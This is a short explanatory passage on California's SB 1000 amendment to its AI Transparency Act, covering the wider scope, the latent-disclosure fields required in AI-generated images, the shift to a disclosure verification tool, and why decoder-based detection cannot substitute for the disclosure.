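California amended its AI Transparency Act weeks after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment, SB 1000, has applied since 30 September 2026 and covers any publicly accessible generative system, while the earlier law covered only those with more than a million monthly users. It also replaces the "AI detection tool" that providers had to offer with a "disclosure verification tool".

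Under the text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), a provider must put a latent disclosure in its images where technically feasible. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and work with the provider's verification tool.

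The provisions on the tool and the disclosure do not mention detection without a mark. A decoder match could not replace the disclosure, because it provides no date or identifier and usually cannot establish the version.

A decoder match fits one part of the California law better, since the tool must help users judge whether a system "created or altered" a picture, which covers both generated pictures and edited photographs. The law excludes minor modifications, such as brightness changes, cropping and scaling. It is unclear from the list whether scaling includes generative upscaling, which adds invented detail, and a decoder test could not measure how much detail was invented.
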